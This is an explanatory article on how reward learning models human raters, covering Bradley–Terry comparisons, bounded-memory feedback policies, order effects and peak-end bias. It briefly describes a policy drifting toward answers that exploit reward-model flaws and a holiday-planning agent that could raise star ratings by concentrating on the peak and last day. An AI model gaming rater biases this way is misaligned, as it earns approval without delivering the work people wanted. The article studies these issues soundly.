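# Modelling human feedback as a bounded-memory policy in reward learning

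## What does reward learning usually assume about the person giving feedback?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system uses people's feedback to infer what they want, instead of following an objective that a programmer wrote. The feedback may be a rating, a choice between two answers, a correction or a demonstration. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT use the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to make a language model's answers more useful and less harmful.

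A rater is the person who gives feedback, also called an annotator, labeller, evaluator or reviewer. An item is what the rater judges in one task: a response, a pair of responses, or a recorded sequence of actions. The goal of reward learning is to recover the target reward, which is the evaluation the rater would give after taking in everything relevant. The computer receives only the rater's label, so to infer preferences from labels, a designer needs a human model, which is an assumed rule for how preferences produce labels.

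Reward learning usually relies on a very simple model of the person giving feedback. It does not account for a rater who skimmed the second paragraph or had forgotten the first by the end. A bounded-memory policy models such a rater as someone who carries a small internal state, updates it while reading, and labels from that state. The idea has no settled name in the literature. Its parts come from separate work on history-dependent rewards, limited attention, partial observability and annotation quality, all of which departs from the same simple model.

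### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard process for language models in three steps. Developers first take a model trained to predict text and train it further on good answers written by people. This gives the model a decent starting style, but good demonstrations are expensive, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer to copy. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write the ideal one.

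In the second step, raters compare answers to the same prompt, and developers use the results to fit a reward model, a function that gives each answer a score. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the final layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train it until the preferred answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. A "policy" is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the policy is the language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the answer. The objective also subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from where it started, because otherwise the policy may drift towards answers that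 score well only because of flaws in the reward model.

The reward model replaces the rater throughout the third step, so any error in interpreting the labels carries over into training. Some newer methods, notably direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The standard form of direct preference optimisation still relies on the same assumption about how raters choose.

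The assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. For two answers A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), it gives

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A's reward exceeds B's by 1, then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the rater prefers A with probability 1/1.37, or 0.73. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The log odds of preferring A equal the difference in reward, so rewards of 5 and 4 predict the same labels as rewards of 1 and 0. This is why Liu and colleagues note that comparisons can identify only reward differences.

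Fitting uses the formula in reverse, inferring the difference in reward from the raters' choices. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is 0.99. In practice, few pairs get a hundred labels, so the reward model has to generalise from features that many pairs share. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models, in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma"; the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second, which was more up to date, but also longer and more cautious. Training on this pair alone could raise the score of any of those features.

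### What a rater does in 2026

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, describes hundreds of contractors who rate ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI. A rater picks a task from a dashboard and reads a real user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation. A summary of the user's earlier interactions with the chatbot sometimes appears above the prompt. The rater then summarises what the user seems to want before rating and critiquing a set of responses.

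Other outlets that covered the 404 Media investigation describe the rating format. According to Clubic, a French technology site, the rater compares four responses, notes at least three points where they match or miss the intended behaviour, and scores each response from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve). International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* gives the same scale. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* adds that these raters flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade factual accuracy.

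A developer who wants comparisons can derive them from scores given to individual responses, but this loses some information. If four responses score 6, 5, 5 and 2, one of the six pairs is a tie, and the basic Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie. The other pairs lose the size of the difference, so 6 over 5 and 6 over 2 both become "preferred". Scoring four responses also takes a lot of reading. By the fourth, the rater has read a conversation, perhaps a user profile, and three other answers, and unless they scroll back they are comparing the fourth with what they remember of the rest.

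### One choice rule for every kind of feedback

Bradley–Terry is the two-option case of Boltzmann rationality, a rule under which a person picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × reward). The rationality parameter, β, controls how reliably the person picks the better option. If three options have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and β is 1, the person picks the best one 67% of the time and the worst 9% of the time. When β is 3, the person picks the best one 95% of the time, and when β is 0, all three are equally likely.

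Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-Rational (Implicit) Choice*, turned this rule into a framework for every kind of feedback. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a compact form of it in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. The designer specifies the options the person could have chosen and the course of action by the robot that each option represents. A comparison is a choice between two recorded courses of action. Pressing an emergency stop is a choice for the robot to stay where it is rather than carry on. A correction is a choice of the improved movement over the original one, and a demonstration is a series of choices, each made over every other action available at that moment.

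To infer the reward function, the designer applies this rule in reverse, starting with a range of candidates and giving more weight to those under which the observed choice was likely. If a person stops a robot heading towards a table, candidates that penalise hitting the table gain weight, and candidates that reward only speed lose it.

The framework lets a designer combine very different signals, and it determines how informative each one is. In a small simulated task, Larian and colleagues found that five demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards more than five comparisons did, but that comparisons narrowed them down more when feedback was unlimited. Demonstrations do well when feedback is limited because each one counts as evidence against all the actions the person did not take, which is justified only if the person had those actions in mind.

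### What the rule leaves out

The reward in the formula is a function of the whole prompt and the whole answer, and nothing in it represents how much of either the rater took in. A second report by Cox (2026), *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, describes contractors who were fired for handing their work to an AI system. People who check other raters' work look for signs of this, such as a rater finishing very quickly. When a rater delegates, the label may reflect another system's evaluation, but under the usual human model it still counts as the rater's own.

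The formula also has no index for the date, the rater or the previous item, so the standard has to stay the same from one item to the next. In the Tom's Hardware account, the Project Lily rater said that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. A 5 given before a change in the guidelines may mean something different from a 5 given after it, but pooling them in one dataset treats them as equal.

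Boltzmann rationality allows for many mistakes, but it assumes that they become more common as the reward gap shrinks and that they don't favour the longer, the first or the more flattering answer. One contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or picked the worst output on purpose. Random choice fits the formula with β at 0, and mixing in some random labels only moves a preference rate of 0.73 closer to 0.5. Deliberately picking the worst output requires a negative β, which the standard setup excludes, so the usual inference on those labels would recover a reversed reward. One anonymous worker's account doesn't show how common this is, and honest raters can also make errors that consistently favour one kind of answer.

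The simple rule still has decent practical support. Liu and colleagues point out that when the reward is linear, fitting it is logistic regression on differences between features, which statisticians understand very well. Errors that don't lean in a particular direction also average out as labels accumulate, so how much harm the rule does depends largely on whether raters' real errors lean one way.

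### Feedback that depends on what came before

Researchers training robots and virtual agents ran into this problem early. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Participants learned in advance whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them by a needlessly long route, and good dogs took the shortest permitted path. After every step, the participant moved a slider, which the researchers coded from −50 for the strongest punishment to +50 for the strongest praise.

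The dog's behaviour followed a script. It acted according to its type for two rounds, and in the third round every dog took the long route. The first step of that round was therefore the same for everyone, and only the history differed.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback on the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. Responses varied widely within each group, but the "bad" group differed clearly from the other two, which did not differ reliably from each other. Earlier studies had noticed that trainers give less feedback as the learner improves. Fatigue would produce the same pattern, but it does not explain why praise for one particular step would turn into punishment.

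When a participant in this task sets the slider to +10 as a formerly bad dog takes the first step of the long route, the label can be read in two ways. Under one human model, the slider is a score for the step itself. The inferred reward for the step is then 10, which is better than doing something that earns no reaction, so the dog should keep doing it. Under another human model, the slider is a comment on progress. The inferred reward is then only 10 more than that of walking through the green, the shortest path may be better still, and the same person may well punish this step next week. To choose between the two readings, the designer has to know what the participant had seen earlier, which a row of data containing only the item and its label doesn't include.

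MacGlashan and colleagues favoured the second reading and made it precise with the advantage function, which is the value of an action minus the average value of what the learner currently does in that situation. Suppose the bad, long and short routes are worth 0, 6 and 10. The trainer should then give the first step of the long route +6 if the dog currently takes the bad route, 0 if it takes the long one, and −4 if it takes the short one. Their algorithm, COACH, uses each piece of feedback as an estimate of the advantage. They showed that it converges to a locally best policy if the feedback follows the advantage function, and they used it to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot.

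Their own data only partly fit this account. It correctly predicts the switch from praise to punishment, but it also predicts feedback near zero for an alright dog that repeats its habit. Participants punished that dog, on average more than they punished the good dog for getting worse. Perhaps they had expected it to improve by then. Computing the advantage function also requires knowing the learner's current policy, which a trainer can only estimate from the behaviour they have watched, so the account implicitly assumes that the trainer has a memory.

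Loftin and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Behaviors via Human-Delivered Discrete Feedback*, studied what can be inferred when a trainer gives no feedback. Some trainers mostly praise and let errors pass, while others mostly scold and let good steps pass. If a trainer praises 90% of correct steps and scolds only 10% of wrong ones, and right and wrong steps are equally common, a step that gets no response is nine times as likely to be wrong as right. The odds reverse for a trainer with the opposite habit. The researchers' algorithms accounted for these habits, and one algorithm inferred each trainer's strategy along with the behaviour being taught. In online studies, the algorithms needed less feedback than methods that treated feedback as a plain numerical reward.

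Both studies treat the trainer as someone with a feedback policy, a rule that gives the probability of each label based on what the rater has seen and the rater's current state. Lindner and El-Assady (2022) called for this kind of realism across the field in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, a position paper without experiments. They argue that human models should be personal, because an expert and a novice can judge different things reliably; contextual, because a doctor may check an AI system's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant; and dynamic, because people learn, tire and lose motivation as they go. They concede that better human models will probably make the learning problem harder, and say that simple models are used mainly because they are tractable. Earlier attempts at realism include B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark in which some simulated raters give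 more weight to what they saw recently. Lindner and El-Assady point out that its designers drew on neither human data nor research on cognitive biases.

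## What is a bounded-memory feedback policy?

The exact definition of a bounded-memory feedback policy starts by treating what the rater sees as a series of observations. An observation may be one step of a robot's movement, a paragraph or a whole response. The policy has four parts:

- M, the set of memory states, or all the summaries of earlier observations that the rater can hold
- m₀, the state in which the rater starts
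- an update rule, m′ = δ(m, o), which gives the next state m′ from the current state m and the observation o
- a label rule, P(label | m, o), which gives the probability of each label from the current state and the current observation

Neither rule changes over time, although the update rule can involve chance. The memory is bounded when M has too few states to distinguish all possible histories, or when old observations fade too fast to affect the label.

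Engineers and economists have long studied this structure, which is known as a finite-state machine or automaton. *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory* (Cover and Hellman, 1970) uses one to choose repeatedly between two experiments based only on the current memory state. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) surveys the statistical work that followed, in which the output usually depends on the memory state alone. A rater can see the current paragraph while labelling, so it makes more sense to let the label depend on both the paragraph and the memory state. *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality* (Salant, 2011) models people choosing from lists in this way. In one of its examples, a person takes the first satisfactory option from a list that can contain four different options. This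 needs one memory state if the choice can depend on the current option, and four if it can't. None of this work is about reward learning, so applying it to raters is an extrapolation.

### A rater with three states

Suppose a rater watches recordings of a robot in which every step is clearly good or bad. The target reward is the number of good steps minus the number of bad ones. The rater has three memory states (bad, neutral and good) and starts at neutral. A good step moves them up one state and a bad step moves them down one. A good step in the good state or a bad step in the bad state leaves them where they are.

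Recording A goes bad, bad, bad, good, good. The first step takes the rater to "bad", the next two change nothing, and the two good steps bring them up to neutral and then to "good". Recording B goes good, good, good, bad, bad, and leaves the rater at "bad". The rater therefore prefers A, even though its target reward is −1 and B's is +1.

If the three states count as −1, 0 and +1, and the rater applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the final states alone, they pick A 88% of the time. A rater who applied it to the full totals would pick A 12% of the time. Collecting more labels from raters like this doesn't help, because they all share the same bias. A has one more bad step than B and one fewer good step, so a reward model that adds up a reward for each step could fit their choices only by valuing a bad step above a good one.

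A counter with seven states, from −3 to +3, is enough for this case. During A it falls to −3 and then rises to −1, and during B it rises to +3 and then falls to +1. With five states, both would end at 0. Seven states are still too few for some other recordings. For example, five good steps and a bad step followed by four good ones both end at +3. The counter needs eleven states to count every five-step recording exactly.

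The rater also has to remember the verdict on A while watching B. With three possible verdicts on A and three possible states for B, the rater must distinguish nine combinations, so comparing two recordings takes more memory than scoring one.

### From no memory to the full history

A rater with a single memory state has no memory, so the label depends only on the current observation. How restrictive this is depends on what counts as an observation. If the rater observes the whole item at once, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model is a one-state policy.

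A rater with a window of length k remembers only the last k observations. If each observation can take two values, a window of three observations has eight possible contents, and each extra observation doubles that number.

Exponential decay replaces the window with a running total, which is multiplied by γ at each step before the new reward is added: m′ = γm + r(o), where r(o) is the reward of the new observation and γ is between 0 and 1. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave one of their simulated raters this memory, with γ = 0.9. The last step then has full weight, a step ten places earlier has a weight of about 0.35, and a step fifty places earlier about 0.005. Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary sum. The running total can take any number of values, so this memory is limited by the fading of older rewards.

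A finite-state controller can have any finite number of states and any update rule, so it includes the counters and windows as special cases. The largest memory is the full history, in which the rater keeps a perfect record of every observation. The table shows the result of applying each type of memory to the two recordings, with good steps worth +1 and bad steps worth −1.

| What the rater keeps | Final value for A | Final value for B | Preferred recording |
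|---|---|---|---|
| Only the last step | +1 | −1 | A (wrong) |
| Last three steps | +1 | −1 | A (wrong) |
| Three-state counter | +1 | −1 | A (wrong) |
| Decaying total, γ = 0.8 | +0.24 | −0.24 | A (wrong) |
| Decaying total, γ = 0.9 | −0.30 | +0.30 | B (right) |
| Seven-state counter | −1 | +1 | B (right) |
| Full history | −1 | +1 | B (right) |

For the decaying total, the preference flips when γ falls below about 0.85. Several very different kinds of memory produce the same wrong choice, so a designer can't tell from this comparison alone which one the rater has.

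The number of states is also an imperfect guide to how far back a memory reaches. A rater with only two states, "no insult so far" and "there was an insult", can remember an insult in the first line of a very long conversation. A rater who remembers only the last hundred lines forgets it at line 101, despite having vastly more states. What a small memory keeps depends on its update rule, which the designer usually doesn't know. Hidden-state reward models, such as those in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022), are meant to learn that rule from the labels.

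### Memory within an item and between items

The definition doesn't specify what happens to the rater's memory between items. If the rater returns to m₀ after each item, memory operates only within an item, so the label can depend on the order of the steps but not on the order of the items. If the rater keeps some or all of the old state, memory also operates between items.

The three-state rater can label the same item differently depending on the state it starts in. If the item consists of one bad step, a rater that starts afresh ends at "bad". A rater that has just watched recording A and carries over its final state starts at "good" and ends at neutral.

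Early and colleagues cite earlier attempts to model each kind. One model included a psychological mode that changes from one query to the next, and another gave more weight to recently viewed steps because human memory is limited. The boundary between the two kinds depends on what the designer counts as an item. Suppose a Project Lily rater scores four responses in a row and remembers the first while reading the fourth. That memory is within the item if the whole set is one item, and between items if each response counts separately. The second choice is riskier if the designer then treats the four scores as independent.

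### Forgetting and inattention

A rater forgets an observation when it changes their memory state but later updates erase its effect. If the rater was inattentive, the observation never changed the state, perhaps because they skimmed it. A designer can represent inattention by adding a step before the update rule, in which the rater perceives a reduced version of the observation or nothing at all. Rational inattention is an economic theory of how people ration their attention.

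A forgetful rater and an inattentive one can produce the same label. The three-state rater, who forgets, watches all of recording A and ends at "good". A rater who looks away during the three bad steps and watches only the last two also ends at "good". A researcher could tell them apart by stopping the recording after the third step and asking for a verdict. The forgetful rater would answer "bad" and the inattentive one "neutral". The remedies also differ, because keeping a running score on paper would help the forgetful rater but would not capture steps the inattentive rater never saw.

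A rater may see a piece of evidence and, given their current memory state, decide not to store it. In the formal model, this has the same effect as never seeing the evidence, because both leave the memory state unchanged. Wilson (2003), in a draft of *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, describes memory as a store with limited capacity, in which people partly control what they keep by focusing on what seems important.

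### How accurate can a small memory be?

*Learning with Finite Memory* (Hellman and Cover, 1970) derives the lowest error rate possible with a given number of memory states. In this problem, a long series of independent observations comes from one of two known sources, and the observer has to say which. The observer's memory is always in one of a fixed number of states. The observer updates the state after each observation and bases the guess only on the current state.

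Suppose that a competent robot takes good steps 70% of the time and an incompetent one 30% of the time, and that both are equally common. With unlimited memory, a rater who watches long enough will almost certainly identify the robot correctly. With N memory states, Hellman and Cover's formula for this symmetric case puts the lowest possible long-run error rate at

1 / (1 + k^(N−1)),

where k is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. This comes to 30% with two states, 16% with three, 3.3% with five and 0.6% with seven. Watching for longer can't reduce it further.

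The proof uses the odds that a rater in a given memory state is watching the competent robot. Berg and colleagues explain that these odds can differ between neighbouring states by at most a fixed factor, which here is k², or 5.44. With three states, the best arrangement has odds of 5.44 to 1 in favour of competence at the top, even odds in the middle, and 5.44 to 1 against at the bottom. A rater who always guesses from the top or bottom state is then wrong once in 6.44 times, which is the 16% in the formula.

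The plain three-state counter does worse than this. With a competent robot, it spends 62% of the time at "good", 27% at neutral and 11% at "bad". If the rater flips a coin at neutral, the error rate is 25%. Hellman and Cover improved on this by making the end states sticky. At "good", the rater moves down after a bad step only with a low probability. The rater therefore spends nearly all their time in the two end states, which are the most informative. The lower that probability, the closer the error comes to 16%, but the probability must stay above zero, because a rater who never leaves an end state is stuck with whatever the first step suggested and is wrong 30% of the time.

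The best rules for a small memory therefore tend to involve chance. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) proves that, for any number of states, there are problems on which every non-random rule with that many states is barely better than guessing, while a random rule with two states is almost always right. Randomness matters less for larger memories. *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) shows that, for any given problem, a fixed number of extra bits lets a non-random rule beat the best random rule without them, however large the memory. So a rater who penalises a mistake on one occasion and lets it pass on another may be using a small memory well, though the inconsistency would count as noise under the usual human model.

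### Order effects without carelessness

Hellman and Cover studied long-run error. The economist Andrea Wilson asked how a person who follows such a rule would look to an outside observer. In *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (2014), she argues that the best use of a limited memory can explain several known biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

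Wilson's 2003 draft derives the best rule for a person who receives a series of signals about which of two equally likely possibilities is true, and who has a small chance of having to decide after each signal. If the person has three or more memory states and this chance is small enough, then under the best rule they start in the middle state, move one state per signal, and almost never leave an end state once they reach it. Wilson's limit on accuracy in this case is the same as Hellman and Cover's.

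In the short run, such a person gives too much weight to first impressions. With three states, one bad signal takes them to "bad", and they will probably disregard the next few good ones. In the long run, they leave the end states often enough for the early signals to stop mattering, and they give too much weight to the most recent ones instead. Two people who see the same evidence can end up with beliefs further apart than before. In Wilson's example, each has four states, numbered from 1 (surest of "low") to 4 (surest of "high"). One starts in state 2 and the other in state 3, and both see one low signal followed by two high ones. The first drops to state 1 and probably stays there. The second drops to state 2 and then climbs to state 4.

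Sticky ends would also change how the three-state rater judges the robot. On recording A, the sticky rater would probably go to "bad" at the first step and stay there, and on B they would stay at "good", so they would rank the two correctly. But if A's steps came in the opposite order (good, good, bad, bad, bad), they would probably end at "good" despite a total of −1, while the plain counter would correctly end at "bad". The sticky rater is swayed by early steps and the plain counter by late ones, even though both have three states. So a rater's small memory isn't enough to predict which way their order effects go.

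Wilson also considers signals of different strengths. When the chance of having to decide is small enough, the best rule ignores all but the strongest kind of signal on each side. A rater who followed this rule might notice every minor flaw in a response without letting any of them affect the label.

Salant reached a similar conclusion about choosing from a list. He cites an internal American Airlines study from 1981, which found that travel agents booked the first flight on their screen 53% of the time. To choose the best option from any list, a person has to remember the best one so far. If n different options could appear, this takes n − 1 memory states, because the person can stop on seeing the best possible option and never has to remember it. Salant proved that any rule with fewer states produces order effects. For at least one pair of options, the person always takes whichever comes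 first, or always takes whichever comes last.

The proof works because, with too few states, two different options must have the same effect when they come first. The person either stops and takes whichever option they saw, or continues in the same state and can no longer tell which of the two it was. The number n counts every option that might appear, however short the actual list. The possible responses to a prompt are practically unlimited, so a rater who couldn't look back would show order effects on some pairs even when comparing only two responses at a time.

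Salant then found that the best rule with a limited number of states is a form of satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. The person remembers a few reference options, and their standard for "good enough" rises as they see better ones. Suppose a rater remembers a response of quality 5 and will immediately accept anything above 7. They take an 8 without waiting for a 9 that comes later, which favours early responses. They pass over a 6 in the middle of the list but take it if it comes last, because it still beats the 5. Salant calls these primacy and recency effects, and finds that the recency effect is weaker.

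In both Wilson's and Salant's models, order effects appear even though the person makes the best possible use of their memory. An order effect in a set of labels is therefore not enough to show that the raters were careless. If memory is the cause, warnings and accuracy bonuses may do little, while showing less material at a time could help. However, neither Wilson nor Salant tested whether people use their memory this well. Wilson also assumes that signals are independent and all concern one fixed fact. That is a fair description of judging whether a robot is competent, but it fits judging an essay less well, because the paragraphs depend on each other and a later one can change what an earlier one meant.

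### What the model leaves out

In the basic model, the rater sees each observation once and loses anything they didn't store, but real raters can usually scroll back. Berg and colleagues describe the study of data streams, a related field of computer science in which an algorithm may sometimes read its input several times. A second pass with the same update rule doesn't necessarily help, though. If the three-state rater watches recording A again, starting from the "good" at which they ended, the three bad steps take them down to "bad" and the two good ones bring them back up to "good". A second pass helps when the rater uses it to check something specific, such as whether the early mistakes outnumbered the later successes. To capture that, the model needs another rule for what the rater looks at next.

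Raters can extend their memory by writing notes. A rater with three memory states and one box to tick has six states in total, because the box can be ticked or empty in each of the three. The summaries and critiques that Project Lily's raters write can make their effective memory larger than what they can hold in mind. How much larger depends on whether they write while reading or afterwards from memory.

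Even a count of items completed is a kind of memory. Berg and colleagues report that if the update rule may change with the number of observations so far, three states are enough to tell two sources apart with arbitrarily small error. One such method tests for longer and longer unbroken runs of the same result, which requires knowing how many observations have been made. They consider this absurd as an account of limited memory, since the count isn't treated as part of the observer's memory. The computer scientist Chandrasekaran had objected early on that almost all the proposed procedures involved hidden memory or degraded performance. A progress bar on a rating page could also supply this count, so a designer who considers only what raters hold in mind may underestimate what they can do.

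The number of states also doesn't measure how hard the rules are to apply. The three-state rater needs very little memory, but could need years of training to judge whether a surgical robot's step was good. Salant acknowledges that his measure leaves out work such as finding the next option or determining which options are available.

A fixed set of memory states also simplifies human recall. Once two histories have led to the same state, the rater in the model can never tell them apart again, though people often can. In the draft, Wilson mentions an earlier model by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, in which people are more likely to recall a past event when it resembles the present situation. For example, a rater who has forgotten an error in the first paragraph may remember it when the last paragraph repeats it. To model this, a designer has to give the rater more memory states than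 their labels normally reveal, and a label rule that uses some of those states only when something in the item triggers recall.

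## How does forgetting within one item change the judgement?

When people judge recordings of a robot, reward learning usually assumes that they score each step separately, give all the steps equal weight and add up the scores. If r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, a recording of T steps is worth

G = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T).

Researchers call a reward of this kind Markovian, because it depends only on the current situation and action. The same scores in a different order give the same total. But order can matter to the task, as when a robot has to fetch a key before it tries a door. A rater who has forgotten whether the robot fetched the key can't judge what it does at the door. Even when order doesn't matter to the task, it can affect the label because the rater remembers some steps better than others.

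### Steps that fade

The simplest model of forgetting is the decaying total, in which each new step multiplies the weight of all the earlier ones by a factor γ below 1. Lee and colleagues call their simulated rater with this memory "myopic". Suppose γ is 0.5, recording C has rewards of 4, 0, 0 and 1, and recording D has 0, 0, 1 and 2. The rater values C at 4/8 + 1 = 1.5 and D at 1/2 + 2 = 2.5, although C's rewards add up to 5 and D's to only 3. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this rater picks D 73% of the time, whereas a rater who weighted all the steps equally would pick C 88% of the time.

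The rater's running total for C goes 4, 2, 1, 1.5. It falls by 2 and then by 1 during the uneventful second and third steps, as the rater forgets the good first step. The uneventful steps at the start of D don't lower the total, because the rater has nothing to forget yet. The same step can therefore change the judgement by different amounts, depending on what came before it.

At the γ of 0.9 that Lee and colleagues used, the rater ranks this pair correctly (3.9 against 2.9), and the preference flips only when γ falls below about 0.76. But over a long recording, even slow forgetting leaves the early steps with little weight. In their walking tasks, where recordings had 50 steps, the last ten carry 65% of the total weight at this γ. Lee and colleagues report that two leading algorithms often did badly with simulated raters who made random errors, but they don't discuss the myopic rater separately.

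### Peaks and endings

In a decaying memory, a disaster fades as quickly as a trivial slip, which doesn't seem to be how people remember. Researchers in reward learning often cite another account, the peak-end rule, which they trace to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *PREFAB* (2026), a paper on having people label their own emotions, defines the rule this way: people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its end, rather than by its average.

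In a simple version of the peak-end rule, the rater averages the peak and the last step. Recording C then scores 2.5 and D scores 2, so this rater correctly prefers C, but they misjudge other pairs. Suppose one robot makes two serious errors worth −4 each, and another makes the same two errors followed by a minor one worth −1. The totals are −8 and −9, but the peak-end scores are −4 and −2.5. The extra error improves the rating because the recording ends less badly. The rater whose memory halves at each step also wrongly prefers the second robot, with scores of −6 and −4.

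The peak-end rule needs very little memory. If step rewards are whole numbers from −4 to 4, nine memory states are enough to store the peak, and the last step doesn't need to be stored because the rater can see it while labelling. Keeping an exact total over 100 steps would take nearly 800 states. That makes the rule a plausible shortcut for a rater with a small memory, but it doesn't show that raters use it.

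*PREFAB* cites earlier work in which the peak-end bias strongly influenced people's retrospective labels. It also notes that conventional studies of the peak-end rule concern single, discrete experiences, while its own participants labelled continuous episodes with several overlapping events. A long exchange with a chatbot is more like those continuous episodes. If one answer is rude, another is wrong and a third is brilliant, the exchange has no obvious peak, so findings from simple experiences may not apply to ratings of AI systems.

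*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) applies the idea to people who take over from a robot when it goes wrong. The takeover shows when the person lost patience, but not which earlier moments they disliked. One hypothesis in the paper is that the person's opinion falls steadily until they intervene, so they prefer every earlier moment to every later one. The other, inspired by the peak-end rule, is that their opinion rises to a peak and then drops. If the peak was at step 6 and the person takes over at step 10, they prefer step 6 to step 8, as under the first hypothesis, but also to step 3.

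Nobody labels the peak, so the method alternates between estimating where it was in each recording and refitting the values to match. It considers only peaks that occur within a limited period before the takeover and are followed by a large enough drop. This differs from the original peak-end rule, which describes how people look back on something that has finished. A person who grabs the controls is judging while it happens, so good results with the peak-and-drop hypothesis would be weak evidence about what raters remember afterwards.

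A bias towards peaks can also arise without human involvement. *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (2026) describes one in reinforcement learning agents that use fading records of recent steps, called traces, to assign each step credit for a reward. The paper suggests that human memory distortions may have a similar origin, but experiments on artificial agents can't establish that. If an agent favours peaks, the bias may therefore come from its own learning algorithm instead of its raters.

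### One equation for many kinds of memory

Early and colleagues replaced the Markovian sum with a more general one:

G = sum over all steps of R(s, a, h′), where h′ = δ(h, s, a).

h and δ correspond to the memory state and update rule of a bounded-memory feedback policy, although the equation doesn't limit the size of h. The reward at each step depends on the situation, the action and the new state h′.

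Fading memories fit this equation if h stores the rater's running verdict and R is the change in that verdict at each step. For recording C, the changes are +4, −2, −1 and +0.5, which add up to the final verdict of 1.5. The same definition of R works for the peak-end rule if h stores the peak as well as the verdicts before and after the latest step. Early and colleagues present their model as generalising restricted ones such as the myopic rater.

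They give two interpretations of h. It may be a feature of the environment that the rater can see but the recorded data omit. For example, a video may show that the robot is holding a key, while the log records only the robot's position. Or h may be part of the rater's psychology, such as a bad mood caused by an earlier blunder. In an appendix, they argue that the choice between the two is a matter of taste, because the learning problem is mathematically the same.

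That is true of fitting the model, but the choice matters once a designer uses the result. The robot should learn to fetch the key if h records whether it has the key, but it may learn to make its mistakes early if h records whether the rater has forgotten them. In a footnote, Early and colleagues raise this problem with the example of a holiday-planning agent that learns from star ratings and could raise them by concentrating on the peak and the last day instead of making the whole holiday good. They leave open whether an agent should maximise the reward with or without the bias, but they think the model has to include the bias either way. To recover the target reward, the designer has to remove the bias, which requires knowing which parts of h are bias. The designer may not be able to tell from the labels alone whether a rater forgot a step or didn't care about it.

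The model also requires that the hidden state not influence the environment, though it can depend on what happens there. This condition holds when someone watches a finished recording, but not when they take over the controls out of annoyance, because their state of mind then changes what the robot does next.

### Learning the hidden state from labels

To learn h, Early and colleagues used recordings labelled only with their total reward, not the reward for each step. They recognised this as multiple instance learning, a branch of machine learning in which each label belongs to a group of examples. They took a type of neural network from that field called a long short-term memory (LSTM), which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers forward as its memory. Training adjusts the update rule, the starting state and the reward function together so that the predicted totals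 match the labels as closely as possible.

They limited the memory to two numbers because they knew that two were enough for their tasks. A designer who models real raters wouldn't know in advance how many are enough. The network that did best overall also passed the current step directly to the part that computes the reward, so its memory only had to hold information from earlier steps. The baseline had no memory and scored each step alone.

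The researchers tested the networks on five tasks in which the past affects the reward. In four, an agent moves around a square towards a treasure zone. The fifth is a modified version of Lunar Lander, a standard simulation of landing a spacecraft. The errors in the table are the average squared differences between the predicted and true totals.

| Task | How the reward depends on the past | Error without memory | Error with memory |
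|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | The treasure costs 1 per step for the first 50 steps, then earns 1 | 130.8 | 0.6 |
| Moving | The treasure zone slides from side to side | 22.2 | 5.3 |
| Key | The treasure counts only after the agent has collected a key | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Charger | The treasure is worth more the longer the agent has charged | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Lunar Lander | The craft earns reward on the pad for 50 steps, then for hovering | 2.3 | 0.5 |

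In Timer, the baseline's predictions were typically off by about 11 points, while those of the network with memory were off by less than one. The Lunar Lander errors are on a different scale and come from the best five of ten training runs, because many of the others got stuck.

Charger shows why the baseline fails. Each step in the charging zone adds 0.02 to the charge, up to a maximum of 1, and each step in the treasure zone then earns a reward equal to the current charge. An agent that charges for 24 steps and spends 70 in the treasure zone earns 0.48 × 70 = 33.6. One that charges for 46 steps and spends 48 in the treasure zone earns 0.92 × 48 = 44.2. The baseline's only input is the agent's position, so it must assign the treasure zone the same value in both cases.

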